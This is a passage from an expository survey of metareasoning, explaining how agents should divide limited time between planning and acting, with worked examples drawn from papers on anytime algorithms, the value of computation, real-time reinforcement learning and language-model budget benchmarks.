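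Dean and Boddy show that for profiles with diminishing returns, this procedure can get arbitrarily close to the best schedule if the blocks are short enough. They assume that switching between problems takes no time or other resources, that the robot knows when each event will occur, and that the best response to one event does not depend on its response to another. They also assume at first that responding takes no time. When it does, the robot has to stop thinking early enough to carry out its current best response, so the deadline for thinking can move whenever it settles on a different response.

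They treat the time needed to draw up the schedule as negligible because the procedure is simple and they expect few events. The collected exam has only two parts and four blocks, so the student could draw up the timetable in seconds. With dozens of questions and no ready-made profiles, scheduling could take a noticeable share of her hour.

### Counting the time spent on the division itself

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, include this time in the total:

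*t* = *t*ₑ + *t*ₘ + *t*ₘₘ.

Here *t*ₑ is the time spent solving the problem, *t*ₘ is the time spent planning how to solve it, and *t*ₘₘ is the time spent deciding how long to plan. Planning is a form of metareasoning, or reasoning about which reasoning to do, and is worthwhile if it speeds up the solving.

An agent that wants a particular result as soon as possible should plan until one more minute of planning would save exactly one minute of solving. In one of Horvitz and Breese's models, the agent has completed a fraction 1 − e^(−*Kt*ₑ) of the problem after solving for *t*ₑ minutes, and its speed *K* increases with planning. Suppose that *K* = 0.05 + 0.01*t*ₘ after *t*ₘ minutes of planning (the numbers are invented) and that the student wants to complete 95% of the problem. Without planning, she needs about 60 minutes. Her best division is 12.3 minutes of planning and 17.3 minutes of solving,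 for a total of just under half an hour.

Horvitz and Breese also study agents that can accept a partial result but lose something with every minute of delay. In the simplest version of another model, the result is worth 1 − 1/(*Kt*ₑ), where *K* = *k*₀ + *lt*ₘ. The constant *k*₀ is the agent's speed without planning, and *l* is how much each minute of planning adds. The ideal solving time *t*ₑ is longer than the ideal planning time *t*ₘ by *k*₀/*l*, no matter how much the agent loses per minute. With the numbers above, the difference is five minutes. If the loss per minute rises, the agent should shorten both by the same amount until it does no planning and starts work at once, as in an exam of ten minutes or less.

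They treat *t*ₘₘ as a small constant, since the agent only has to put a few numbers into a formula. In one of their examples this takes 0.01 seconds, while the best time to spend on the problem itself is about nine seconds. But someone has to derive the formula and estimate its constants beforehand. If the exam student needed three minutes to calculate the best *s* for her sixty-minute exam, she would have 57 minutes left and could earn at most 68.9 marks. She would earn 71.6 by guessing ten minutes instead.

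### How hard the best division is to find

Conitzer and Sandholm show in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that, for several common forms of the problem of dividing limited time between choosing and working, there is probably no method that is both exact and always fast.

They describe a newspaper company with a fleet of delivery trucks in each of three cities. The orders arrive by midnight, and each fleet needs its routes by 5 a.m. The company has default routes for all three fleets and can save money by running an anytime algorithm to improve them. It knows exactly how much it would save on each fleet for every amount of computing time. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5, for example by spending three hours on the first fleet and two on the second. If the routes were due at 6 a.m. instead, it could save 4 by spending all six hours on the third fleet.

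The sixth hour is worth so much because the third fleet's profile does not have diminishing returns. Five hours on that fleet can save at most 2.5, because otherwise the company would have chosen it for the earlier deadline. The sixth hour must therefore add at least 1.5. A scheduler that looked only for the best improvement over the next hour could easily miss this gain.

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that deciding whether the company can reach a given total saving is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof uses the knapsack problem, in which each item has a cost and a value, and someone must choose items that reach a target value without exceeding a budget. For an item with cost *c* and value *v*, they construct a profile that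 stays at zero for *c* steps and then rises by one per step until it reaches *v*. Deciding which problems to work on is then equivalent to deciding which items to pack.

If every profile has diminishing returns, a fast exact method exists, as in Dean and Boddy's scheduling. Conitzer and Sandholm argue that real procedures often don't meet this condition. Many have a set-up phase that produces nothing, and some start improving again when they switch to a different kind of search.

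In their next problem, the agent must choose one of several actions and can spend time evaluating them first. For example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper but has time to test only some of the sites. Finding the best first test is NP-hard (at least as hard as an NP-complete problem), even if each action allows only one test.

They also consider an agent that must identify its situation by asking a limited number of questions. A robot has reached a gap that could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and a wrong guess will destroy it. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, but if it has time for two, it should first drop an object and listen for it to land. The best first test depends on the time available, as the best first question did in the two-period exam. This problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe makes it harder still.

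These results concern exact solutions and worst cases, so they don't rule out fast rules that come close to the best division or find it in most cases. Conitzer and Sandholm say they are not arguing against metareasoning, and they list both kinds of rule as topics for research. The hardness of the truck problem also depends on large numbers. For an exam with ten questions and sixty one-minute steps, a program that knew all the profiles could find the best division by building a table, question by question, in fewer than 19,000 comparisons. A computer would finish almost at once, but a student who made one comparison a second would need more than five hours.

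The results also do not show that a good approximate rule exists for any particular problem. Anyone who proposes one still has to show how much it loses, which can range from 0.002 marks in Huynh and Majumdar's example to most of the savings on the trucks.

### Exams for language models

Two groups have recently given language models something close to the examination problem. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on mathematics exams of five, ten or twenty questions. Each model saw all the questions and their point values together, and had a single budget of tokens (the word fragments that a model produces) for all its reasoning. Reasoning about which questions to work on therefore left fewer tokens for answering them.

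The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. On the twenty-question exams, they spent much less effort on later questions (a correlation of −0.48), and effort correlated only weakly with point value (0.11). When the hardest questions came first and carried the fewest points, the two strongest models still started with them and scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first.

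Fan and colleagues also told the models to plan how to divide the budget. In the longest exams, the share of questions that the five smaller models worked on seriously rose from 40% to 54%. The models spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it towards the more valuable questions. Spreading effort helps only if the extra questions are worth attempting. On average, about a third of the models' tokens already went on questions that they could not answer even when given each one alone with a large budget.

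Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *R^3-Bench*, measured how much models lose by dividing their budgets badly. They gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, contests of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. They also ran each model on every problem separately, five times at each of several budget levels, to get a performance profile. They used these profiles to find the best division of the contest budget by solving a small knapsack problem. This division beat the model's own result in 71 of 72 comparisons and equalled it in the other. When the models had no tools, the average difference was 1.16 correct answers out of six.

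Part of this gap arises because Wang and colleagues calculated the best division after seeing how each model performed on the same problems, whereas the model had to judge their difficulty during the contest. But the models also made systematic mistakes. Without tools, every model was less accurate on the last problem than on the first, although the problems were in random order. In the contests with tools, most models with very small budgets tended to miss problems they could have solved because they had spent the budget on others. With larger budgets, they more often abandoned a problem after partial progress.

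Wang and colleagues then tested a simple rule that made three of the models try every problem briefly before taking a second step on any of them. In these contests, the models could run code and had very small budgets. All three improved at programming, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 2.60 correct answers to 4.10. Results in the other subjects were mixed, and one model's score in abstract reasoning fell from 1.22 to 0.48. Wang and colleagues suggest that a short attempt at a programming problem produces test results that help show whether more work will be worthwhile, while a short attempt at the other problems often uses part of the budget without revealing much.

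## Deciding when to stop thinking

An agent that divides its time in advance needs to know how useful its thinking will be. An agent can also decide as it goes, by judging before each step of thinking whether the likely improvement is worth the delay.

### The value of a computation

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces this idea to two papers from 1968. J. E. Matheson borrowed it from the theory of how much a decision maker should pay for information. I. J. Good proposed it independently for chess programs, which would examine a line of play only if doing so was likely enough to lead to a better move. Good later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that solve this problem optimally before they act. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes Good's chess procedure as fairly simple and nearly practical, but far from optimal.

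Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the idea into a general theory, partly in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, they defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it performs the computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. If the agent will perform one computation and then act, this becomes

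value = E[max U′(*a*)] − U(α) − TC(*t*).

α is the action that looks best now, and U(α) is its estimated utility. U′(*a*) is the agent's estimate of the utility of action *a* after the computation, and E is the average over the computation's possible results. TC(*t*) is the utility lost because the computation takes time *t*.

Suppose a program's best action so far is worth 10. A two-second computation has a 20% chance of revealing an action worth 16, and otherwise reveals nothing. The expected improvement is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If each second of delay reduces the payoff by 0.5, the computation has a net value of 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so the program should keep thinking. If each second reduces the payoff by 0.7, the net value is 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, so the program should act.

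Thinking can also help by exposing a bad choice. Suppose α is equally likely to be worth 14 or 6, and the next best action is worth 9. A program that finds out α's value first will get 14 half the time and 9 the other half, an average of 11.5. But if the next best action is worth only 5, the program will choose α whatever it finds out, so the computation only wastes time. In *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter by Russell and Wefald, Liu (1999) gives this as one of two reasons not to compute. The other is that the expected gain is smaller than the loss from the delay.

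The formula separates the value of an action from the value lost to delay, which works only if a delay lowers the value of every action by the same amount. Dudley's choices don't meet this condition. The rescue on foot takes 34 steps and the telephone call takes 17. If he thinks for 20 of his 50 steps, he only has time to telephone, so the delay doesn't affect both plans equally. The formula also fails if each period of delay multiplies an action's value by 0.9, since one period then removes 1 from an action worth 10 and 1.6 from an action worth 16. In such cases the agent has to estimate what each action will be worth when the computation ends, and compare the best of these with the value of acting now.

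### Looking one computation ahead

The simplest way to use the formula is to treat each computation as if it were the last before acting. The agent continues if any single computation has a positive value, and otherwise stops.

This rule can make the program stop thinking too early. Suppose the best action is again worth 10, and another action is worth 16 if two conditions both hold and nothing otherwise. Each condition has an independent 50% chance of holding, and checking one subtracts 0.5 from the payoff. The second action is worth 4 on average, or 8 if the first check succeeds, which is still less than 10. Since neither check alone can change the program's choice, the rule gives each a value of −0.5 and the program acts at once.

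If the program always makes both checks, it has a 25% chance of gaining 6, so its expected gain is 1.5, or 0.5 after subtracting 0.5 for each check. It can do better by making the second check only if the first succeeds. The second check is then worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the whole plan is worth 0.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 = 0.75.

Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, show that the single-step assumption does not hold in general, but their program for the board game Othello used it. The program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method for such games, and examined significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way.

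Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule recommends another computation, the best possible policy also continues. The rule can, however, stop too early. Its advice to stop is certain to be right only if it would also stop in every situation that further thinking could lead to. In the example above, the rule would continue after a successful first check, so its advice to stop at the beginning is not guaranteed to be right.

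### Thinking as a stopping problem

Hay and colleagues treat a whole course of thinking as a Markov decision process, a model with states, actions, chance transitions and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Here a state is the list of results the agent has obtained so far. In each state, the agent either performs another computation at cost *c*, or stops and takes the action that looks best. A policy that stops after *N* computations is worth

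E[max μ(*a*) − *cN*],

where μ(*a*) is the expected utility of action *a* given the results obtained by then. The fixed cost *c* is a simplification, as Hay and colleagues acknowledge.

Under the best policy, the average number of computations is provably at most the value of complete knowledge divided by *c*, the penalty for each computation. If complete knowledge would improve the agent's result by 1.5 on average and each computation carries a penalty of 0.5, the agent will perform at most three computations on average.

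In a particular case the agent may run many more simulations. Suppose one action succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal chances. The agent can simulate the second action to find out which. Each success doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate and each failure halves them, so after equal numbers of both the odds are even again. If simulations take little enough time, the best policy is then to continue, and this can happen any number of times. The agent will eventually stop with probability one, but it may use more time than the decision was worth. It cannot recover that time, so whether it should continue depends only on how much longer it would take and what it would gain.

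For some problems, Hay and colleagues can set a limit on how many simulations the best policy will run. If the second action's success rate is equally likely to be anything from zero to one, each new simulation tends to shift the agent's estimate less than the one before. When a success is worth 1 and each simulation subtracts 0.01 from the agent's payoff, the best policy never runs more than 22 simulations.

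The best computation to perform first can depend on the value of an option that the computation does not examine. In one example, action A is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, action B is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, with both values equally likely in each case, and a third action has a known value. The agent can find out the exact value of A or B, but each investigation reduces its payoff by 0.2. If the known action is worth 0, investigating A first raises the expected payoff by 0.05 over acting at once, while investigating B first raises it by 0.0125. If the known action is worth 1, investigating B first is better, with a gain of 0.2 compared with 0.1375 for A. An agent therefore cannot always find the best first computation by giving each option a fixed priority and starting with the highest.

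Finding the best policy exactly can take a lot of computation, so Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" rule that considers any number of further computations as long as they all concern the same action. This rule would solve the problem with the two conditions, because both checks concern the second action. In tests with 25 actions, it clearly outperformed the one-step rule, which soon reached positions where no single computation could change its choice.

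Hay and colleagues used related estimates to control a program that played Go on a small board. The program could save unused simulations for later moves, so using a simulation meant losing what it might have contributed to a later move. They were unsure whether anyone could estimate this loss accurately, so they chose a fixed value for it by trial. With 10,000 simulations per move, the program won 64% of its games against a version that used a standard method for choosing simulations.

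### Watching a procedure as it runs

An agent that runs an anytime algorithm can use its performance profile to calculate a stopping time in advance. In one of Horvitz and Breese's models, the quality after *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−*kt*) and each second subtracts *c* from the value of the result, so the best time to stop is ln(*k*/*c*)/*k*. With *k* = 0.1, doubling *c* from 0.04 to 0.08 cuts the stopping time from about nine seconds to about two. If *c* is at least as large as *k*, the agent should not start the algorithm.

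A performance profile describes an algorithm's average run, but the current run may be going much better or worse. Hansen and Zilberstein's *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving* introduces a method for deciding during the run whether to stop. The method accounts for how variable the algorithm's performance is, how the value of an answer changes with time, and how well the quality of the current answer can be estimated.

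Suppose a search will find an answer that is 6 better than the current one, after either two seconds or ten, with equal chances. Each second of searching reduces the net gain by 0.7. A program that always stops after two seconds gains 0.5 × 6 − 1.4 = 1.6 on average, and one that always runs for ten seconds loses 1. A program that checks after two seconds can stop if it has the answer and otherwise continue, since the remaining eight seconds subtract 5.6 and are certain to add 6. On average this program gains 1.8, minus any reduction from the check itself. If that reduction is more than 0.2, the program does better to stop after two seconds without checking.

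The monitor has its own stopping problem, which includes deciding when to check the algorithm's progress. Carlin and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Monitoring of Distributed Anytime Algorithms*, note that monitoring can also be treated as a Markov decision process. Solving that process also takes computation.

### The regress of deciding how to decide

In 1967, the decision theorist Leonard Savage pointed out that someone who bets on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would "entail paradox."

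Suppose the program from the first example does not know whether it loses 0.5 or 0.7 for each second it spends, and considers both equally likely. If it always performs the two-second computation, it gains 0.2 half the time and loses 0.2 the other half, so on average it does no better than by acting at once. If it works out the rate of loss first, it can perform the computation only when the rate is 0.5, which gains 0.1 on average before subtracting the time spent finding the rate. Since the average rate is 0.6 a second, finding it is worthwhile only if that takes less than a sixth of a second. Deciding whether to find the rate also takes time, and so does deciding whether to make that decision.

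In this example, the amount at stake falls from one level to the next, but the time required may not. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* warns that choosing the best deliberation may itself require an extremely large amount of computation. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls the regress "Hamlet's problem". Step-logic avoids a similar regress about timekeeping because its clock runs in parallel with reasoning, whereas deciding whether to think takes time away from thinking.

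### Lipman's fixed point

The regress is also a problem for economists who model people with limited powers of reasoning. If finding the best action is too hard for a person, it seems inconsistent to assume that they can find the best *procedure* for choosing an action. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that this assumption can be consistent.

In one of Lipman's examples, a person can take $100 or a payment that depends on a 500-digit number. The payment is nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. They know the rule but not which payment it implies, so they are uncertain about something that their information already settles. They could try to compute the answer, but they may not know how hard this is or whether their calculator can do it. They could buy a book of algorithms to help them choose a method, but they may also be uncertain about the book.

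Lipman starts with the set of actions and adds every procedure for choosing among them. The agent is also uncertain about these procedures, so Lipman adds every procedure for resolving that uncertainty, and so on. A fixed point of this process is a set of options that already contains every available way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about the options in it.

The finite levels are not always enough, because a procedure could use one computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on without end, and so belong to no finite level. Lipman therefore continues the construction beyond the finite levels and proves that it always reaches a fixed point, provided that no single computation reveals too much. The finite levels are enough if the number of computations in a procedure is bounded, each computation has finitely many possible results, and each concerns finitely many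 levels of uncertainty. The exam student plausibly meets these conditions, since each of her thoughts takes some minimum time and the exam ends.

At the fixed point, there is no higher level at which to decide how to choose. The person takes whichever option seems best to them, even if they are badly mistaken about it. Lipman concludes that we can consistently model a person with limited rationality as choosing the procedure they perceive as optimal.

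This removes the contradiction from the theory but doesn't give an agent a method for deciding. Lipman stresses that the modeller, not the agent, goes through the levels, and that the proof does not show how to construct the final set. The model also takes the agent's perceptions as given and assumes that the agent can see which option seems best without spending any time, whereas a student with twelve seemingly promising ways to plan her exam would need time to compare them.

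### Thinking before or after the problem arises

In *Thinking Ahead*, Bolton and Faure-Grimaud (2005) study a problem in which thinking uses only time. A decision maker can invest in a project, which then ends up in one of two situations. In each, they must choose between a safe action and a risky one whose payoff they do not yet know. They can work out which is better before investing or wait until they know which situation they are in. Each attempt to work this out either reveals the risky payoff or fails, and a failed attempt uses up a period. Payoffs lose value with every period of delay.

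The following figures are invented. The two situations are equally likely, the safe action pays 10, and the risky one has a 70% chance of paying 16 and otherwise pays nothing. Each attempt at thinking succeeds half the time, and each period multiplies later payoffs by 0.9. The table shows the value of three strategies.

| Cost of investing | Invest, then think | Think about one situation, then decide whether to think about the other | Think about both, then invest |
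|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.62 | 9.21 | 8.91 |
| 6 | 5.62 | 5.67 | 5.60 |
| 8 | 3.62 | 3.90 | 3.95 |

The investment is worth making in every row, so the decision maker is not thinking about whether to invest. Thinking ahead lets them act promptly once they have paid for the project, but it delays the project itself. When the investment cost is low, the project's net gain is large, so delaying it loses a lot. As the cost rises, delay loses less, and it matters more that returns come soon after payment.

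In the middle row, the decision maker invests at once if the first situation turns out to pay 16, and thinks about the second only if the first pays 10. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud use this to explain "satisficing", Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. Simon's critics objected that theories of satisficing assume a level that counts as good enough. In this model, the level follows from the cost of delay.

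They also find that when there are too many future situations to think about, it is best to act at once on a guess and leave the thinking until a problem arises. They offer this as one answer to the regress. It shows that a person can sometimes do well without planning their deliberation, but the decision maker in their model knows which strategy is best without spending a period finding out. Someone who first had to work out the table above would already have delayed the project.

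### Rules, learned estimates and compiled policies

Real programs have to stop the regress somewhere. *Defeasible Decisions* recommends accepting that the highest level of reasoning will be less than optimal, and questions whether "optimal" means anything when the agent could always extend its analysis.

A program can follow a fixed rule that takes little time to apply, such as always performing the two-second computation. If the penalty per second is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, this rule loses an average of only 0.1 compared with knowing the penalty without spending time to find out. But if the penalty rises to 2 per second, the rule loses 2.8 each time. A fixed rule therefore limits the time spent deciding whether to think, but not the loss from a bad decision.

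An agent can use learned estimates to adjust the rule to the problem. In the Go experiments, Hay and colleagues found a suitable cost per simulation by playing many games with different values. During play, the program then only had to compare its estimates with that number. Someone still has to decide how many games to use for calibration. The method also depends on future games being similar to earlier ones, so it cannot help Dudley on his first rescue, when he has no earlier rescues to learn from.

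With a compiled policy, more of the work of choosing computations happens before the agent starts deliberating. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) formalizes deciding how to decide as a search for a policy that specifies which computation to perform in each belief state. Once a designer has found such a policy, the agent can follow it without working out the value of each computation. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* credits Russell and Wefald with a general method for precompiling parts of this work so that a program can efficiently estimate the effects of individual computations.

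The designer still has to decide how long to spend on compiling. If compiling takes 100 units of time and the resulting policy saves 0.1 units per decision, it takes a thousand decisions to recover the time spent. Compiling may be worthwhile for a program that plays Othello all day, but not for a person making a choice they will face once.

None of these methods removes the regress, because each leaves open whether the rule, the training or the compiling was worth the resources it took. They do keep the regress from using up the agent's time during a decision. Another approach, bounded optimality, compares whole programs the machine could run and does not require the agent to justify each decision to think.

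### Options that the agent has not thought of

All these calculations assume that an agent can be wrong to act too soon. Douven (2002), in *Decision theory and the rationality of further deliberation*, objects that standard Bayesian decision theory relies on the fiction that the agent is simply given its options. The theory therefore ignores how the agent arrived at them, although this matters to how we judge the decision.

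Suppose the exam student has thought of starting with question 1, for an expected 10 marks, or question 2, for 8. She chooses question 1. A few seconds' reading would have shown her that question 7 offered 16 marks for the same work. She chose the option with the highest expected utility among those she had considered, so her choice is rational under the standard theory. Most people would say that she should have looked further. Douven argues that a theory can take such considerations into account and still be recognizably Bayesian.

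A defender of the standard theory can reply that reading on was also one of the student's options, and that she could evaluate it without knowing about question 7. In the first example, the only information available to the program was that it had a 20% chance of finding an action worth 16, and that was enough to show that thinking was worthwhile. If the student has learned from past exams that later questions are often better, and reading them takes little time, then starting at once did not maximise her expected utility.

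Her option has to be "read on" rather than "find question 7", though, because she isn't sure she will find it. Schwarz (2020) argues that an agent's options should include no information the agent is unsure of, but should be detailed enough to distinguish all the available acts. These requirements often conflict, and Schwarz finds every existing account of options inadequate.

The reply also assumes that the student has some idea of what reading on is worth. If she has to work this out first, the regress returns. If it has never occurred to her that she could read on, her choice still meets the theory's standard. To criticise her, we then need a standard that doesn't depend on her own beliefs, such as how many marks she would have earned if she habitually read the whole paper first.

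## Decision processes that keep running while the agent computes

A fixed penalty for each computation represents the loss from delay, but not how the world changes during the delay. A model of Dudley's problem has to include those changes, because the train gets closer while he thinks. In the usual Markov decision process, the state of the world changes from step to step, but not while the agent is thinking.

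In a standard Markov decision process, the agent observes a state *s* and chooses an action *a*, and the world then moves to a new state *s*′ with probability p(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). The state does not change while the agent chooses, however long that takes. Only actions count as steps, so an agent that thinks for an hour between two moves uses no more steps than one that moves at once. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call this arrangement turn-based, because the world pauses while the agent chooses and the agent pauses while the world changes. It suits chess without a clock. They write that researchers who apply it to real-time problems rely on tricks such as pausing a simulated world or ensuring that the agent chooses almost instantly.

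Without this assumption, a modeller has to specify a default action, which is what the agent does while it is still undecided, such as standing still or continuing as before. The modeller also has to specify whether the agent can think and act at the same time.

### Thinking as an action

In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015) make thinking one of the agent's actions. They call it NOP, for "no operation", and the agent can plan only while performing it. The effect of NOP on the world depends on the problem. A robot on level ground may stay where it is, while a drone has to use power to stay in the air or else lose height.

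Suppose a rower knows a 20-minute route to a landing stage, and three minutes of planning would reveal a 12-minute one. In still water, planning reduces the total to 15 minutes. If the boat drifts away from the landing stage during planning, and each minute of drifting adds two minutes of rowing, the total rises to 3 + 12 + 6 = 21 minutes, so the rower should set off at once. If the boat drifts towards the landing stage, and each minute saves two minutes of rowing, the total is only nine minutes. How much time planning saves or loses therefore depends on the default action, which is what happens while the rower plans.

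To decide whether to think, the agent has to consider both its position in the world and how far its planning has got. Lin and colleagues combine these in a pair (*s*, χ), where *s* is the state of the world and χ is the planner's configuration, meaning everything the planner needs in order to resume where it stopped. The function *f*(*s*, χ) gives the action that the unfinished plan recommends in state *s*. The agent has two choices:

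- If it chooses NOP, the world moves to *s*′ with probability p(*s*′ | *s*, NOP), and the planner advances from χ to its next configuration.
- If it chooses *f*(*s*, χ), the world moves to *s*′ with probability p(*s*′ | *s*, *f*(*s*, χ)), and χ stays the same.

Each choice has a cost, and the agent tries to reach its goal at the lowest expected total cost. Lin and colleagues prove that the pairs form a Markov decision process of the same kind as the original, so the agent can choose optimally from the current pair alone.

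They also prove that if the planner solves the original problem in *n* instructions, solving this combined problem takes time at most polynomial in *n*. To show this, they run the planner until it finishes, record every configuration it passes through, and pair each one with every state of the world. Standard methods can then solve the resulting process in time polynomial in its size. That size can still be enormous. A grid of 10,000 cells and a planner that takes a million instructions give ten billion pairs.

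This result is of little use to an agent short of time, because constructing the combined problem in this way requires the agent to finish the planning it was deciding whether to do. It could avoid this if it already knew how the planner would progress, but in practice it doesn't. It would also have to decide how much time to spend on the combined problem, which brings back the regress of deciding how to decide. Lin and colleagues conclude that optimal metareasoning of this kind is "utterly impractical" and turn to approximations.

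### Predicting the next round of planning

Their approximate method uses an anytime planner called Bounded RTDP, which simulates trips to the goal. For each action, the planner keeps an upper and a lower bound on the expected cost of reaching the goal. When the agent interrupts it, the planner recommends the action with the lowest upper bound.

The agent then estimates the value of a computation, which is the expected cost of acting now minus the expected cost of thinking for one more round. As in the one-step rule, it looks only one round ahead, but it repeats the estimate at every step. It assumes that each upper bound will fall by no more than it fell in the previous round. In the more successful version of the method, the agent assumes that all the bounds will fall by the same fraction ρ of their previous drops, and that every value of ρ between zero and one is equally likely.

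For example, suppose action A has an upper bound of 50, which fell by 4 in the last round, and action B has one of 52, which fell by 12. After another round, the bounds will be 50 − 4ρ and 52 − 12ρ. B will have the lower bound if ρ is more than a quarter, so the agent has a 75% chance of switching to B. The lower of the two bounds will average 45.75, compared with 48 if the agent stays with A. If the agent's state doesn't change while it thinks, another round is worthwhile if the time it takes is worth less than 2.25. If the state does change, the agent has to make this comparison for the states where it might end up.

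Lin and colleagues tested the method in four simulated worlds, each a grid of 100 by 100 cells with strong winds. For each world, the third column of the table shows the expected cost of the agent's starting policy divided by that of the best policy, ignoring the computation needed to find the best policy. This ratio is an upper limit on how much thinking could help.

| World | Effect of thinking on position | Limit on improvement | Result |
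|---|---|---|---|
| Changeable winds | none | about 11-fold | better than every simple rule, at all costs tested |
| The same, but thinking and acting are very expensive in the first cell | none | 8.6-fold | does well by leaving the first cell quickly |
| Winds move the agent as it thinks, mostly away from the goal | large | 3.8-fold | little gain |
| The same, with a helpful wind along the top edge | large | 1.8-fold | much better than in the third world |

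Under the simple rules, the agent planned either for a fixed number of rounds before setting off or at each step with a fixed probability. These rules needed different settings in different worlds, while the approximate method needed no tuning. In the third world, planning for one to three rounds at the start and then acting was close to optimal. The approximate method did well in many runs there, but sometimes got stuck because the wind blew the agent into a cell it had never evaluated. The agent had no record of how the bounds had changed in that cell, so it had to think again, and the wind then blew it into another unfamiliar cell.

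The clearest successes thus came in the two worlds where the agent stays in place while it thinks, so delay amounts to a penalty. The third world is more like Dudley's, because a little too much thinking can make the goal almost impossible to reach.

### Planning in parallel with execution

Lin and colleagues' agent cannot plan while it moves, and they suggest relaxing this restriction in future work. *Deliberation Scheduling for Time-Critical Sequential Decision Making* by Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues (1993) had already described a scheme without it, in which a simulated robot has one module that plans and another that acts. The modules run at the same time. The acting module sends the robot's current state to the planning module, which sends back its latest policy.

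The planning module considers only a subset of the possible states, which Dean and colleagues call the envelope. It might begin with the states along a single path to the goal. It can then add states the robot may stray into, remove states it has probably left for good, or improve the choice of actions within the envelope. Each round of improvement takes time proportional to the cube of the envelope's size, so doubling the envelope makes a round take about eight times as long. If the robot leaves the envelope, it follows preset reflexes, such as staying where it is.

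While the planner works, the robot continues with its old policy π. A new policy is therefore useful only if it suits the place where the robot will be when it arrives. If planning takes *n* steps and the robot is now in state *x*, the part of its prospects that depends on the new policy is worth

Σ P(*x*′ | *x*, π, *n*) · V(*x*′),

where P is the probability that π takes the robot from *x* to *x*′ in *n* steps, and V(*x*′) is the value of following the new policy from there. A perfect plan for the current corridor is worth nothing if the robot will have left it by then.

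Dean and colleagues tested the scheme in a building with 1,422 locations. The robot could face four ways in each, giving 5,688 states, and its movements succeeded 80% of the time. It chose among 24 planning strategies, using statistics from about 4,000 earlier runs. On 25 test journeys, it averaged 71 steps. A robot that planned over the whole building and received a new policy after each round of improvement averaged 87. One that waited for the planner to finish averaged 246.

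Most of the improvement thus came from using unfinished policies. Choosing what to plan saved another 16 steps, a difference that Dean and colleagues call small but statistically significant. They describe the results as preliminary because the program still had bugs. The choice of strategy depended on many practice journeys in the same kind of building.

### An action that arrives one step late

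In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from the rewards that follow its actions. Ramstedt and Pal give such an agent exactly one step to choose each action. While it computes, the action it chose in the previous step is affecting the world.

The world's state alone is therefore not enough to predict what happens next. Suppose a robot on a number line can move left, move right or stay, and should stop at position 5. It is at position 4. If it has already chosen to move right, it will reach 5 during this step and should now choose to stay. If it has already chosen to stay, it will still be at 4 and should now choose to move right. A policy whose only input is the robot's position cannot distinguish these cases.

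The robot never settles if it follows the usual turn-based rule of moving towards 5 and staying once it is there, although this rule would be perfect if the environment paused while the robot computed. Starting at 4 with a move to the right pending, the robot passes through positions 5, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 4, and then repeats the cycle.

Ramstedt and Pal solve this by enlarging the state to a pair (*s*, *a*), where *a* is the pending action. The probability of the next pair is

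p(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · π(*a*′ | *s*, *a*).

The first factor describes how the pending action changes the world, and the second is the probability that the agent meanwhile chooses *a*′ as its next action. The next pair depends only on the current pair and the agent's policy, which restores the Markov property. Ramstedt and Pal prove that acting in real time in the original world is equivalent to taking turns in this enlarged one, so existing learning methods still apply.

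Agents may learn more slowly, however, when the world keeps changing while they compute. In tests on simulated bodies that learn to move, a standard method called Soft Actor-Critic did worse in the real-time versions, where it had to learn from experience that each chosen action takes effect one step later. Ramstedt and Pal built knowledge of this delay into a new method, which learned faster in real time and reached higher rewards. In four of six tasks, it did better in real time than Soft Actor-Critic did when the world waited. They attribute that result partly to another change, using one neural network to both choose and evaluate actions, so it does not show that delay is harmless.

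The model becomes unwieldy when choosing an action takes many steps. With five possible actions and ten pending at once, the model would need nearly ten million versions of each state of the world, one for each possible sequence of pending actions. Ramstedt and Pal instead require a slower agent to divide its computation into stages that each fit within one step.

### Losses from inaction and from delay

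Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, allow computation to take any number of steps. They add a default policy β to the decision process, which controls the agent whenever it has no action ready. They then compare the agent with an ideal one that takes the best action at every step, and split the difference in reward into three parts:

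total loss = loss from learning + loss from inaction + loss from delay.

Loss from learning occurs even if the environment pauses while the agent computes, because the agent has to try out actions. Loss from inaction occurs when the default policy acts in the agent's place, and loss from delay occurs because the agent's own actions respond to a state that has since changed.

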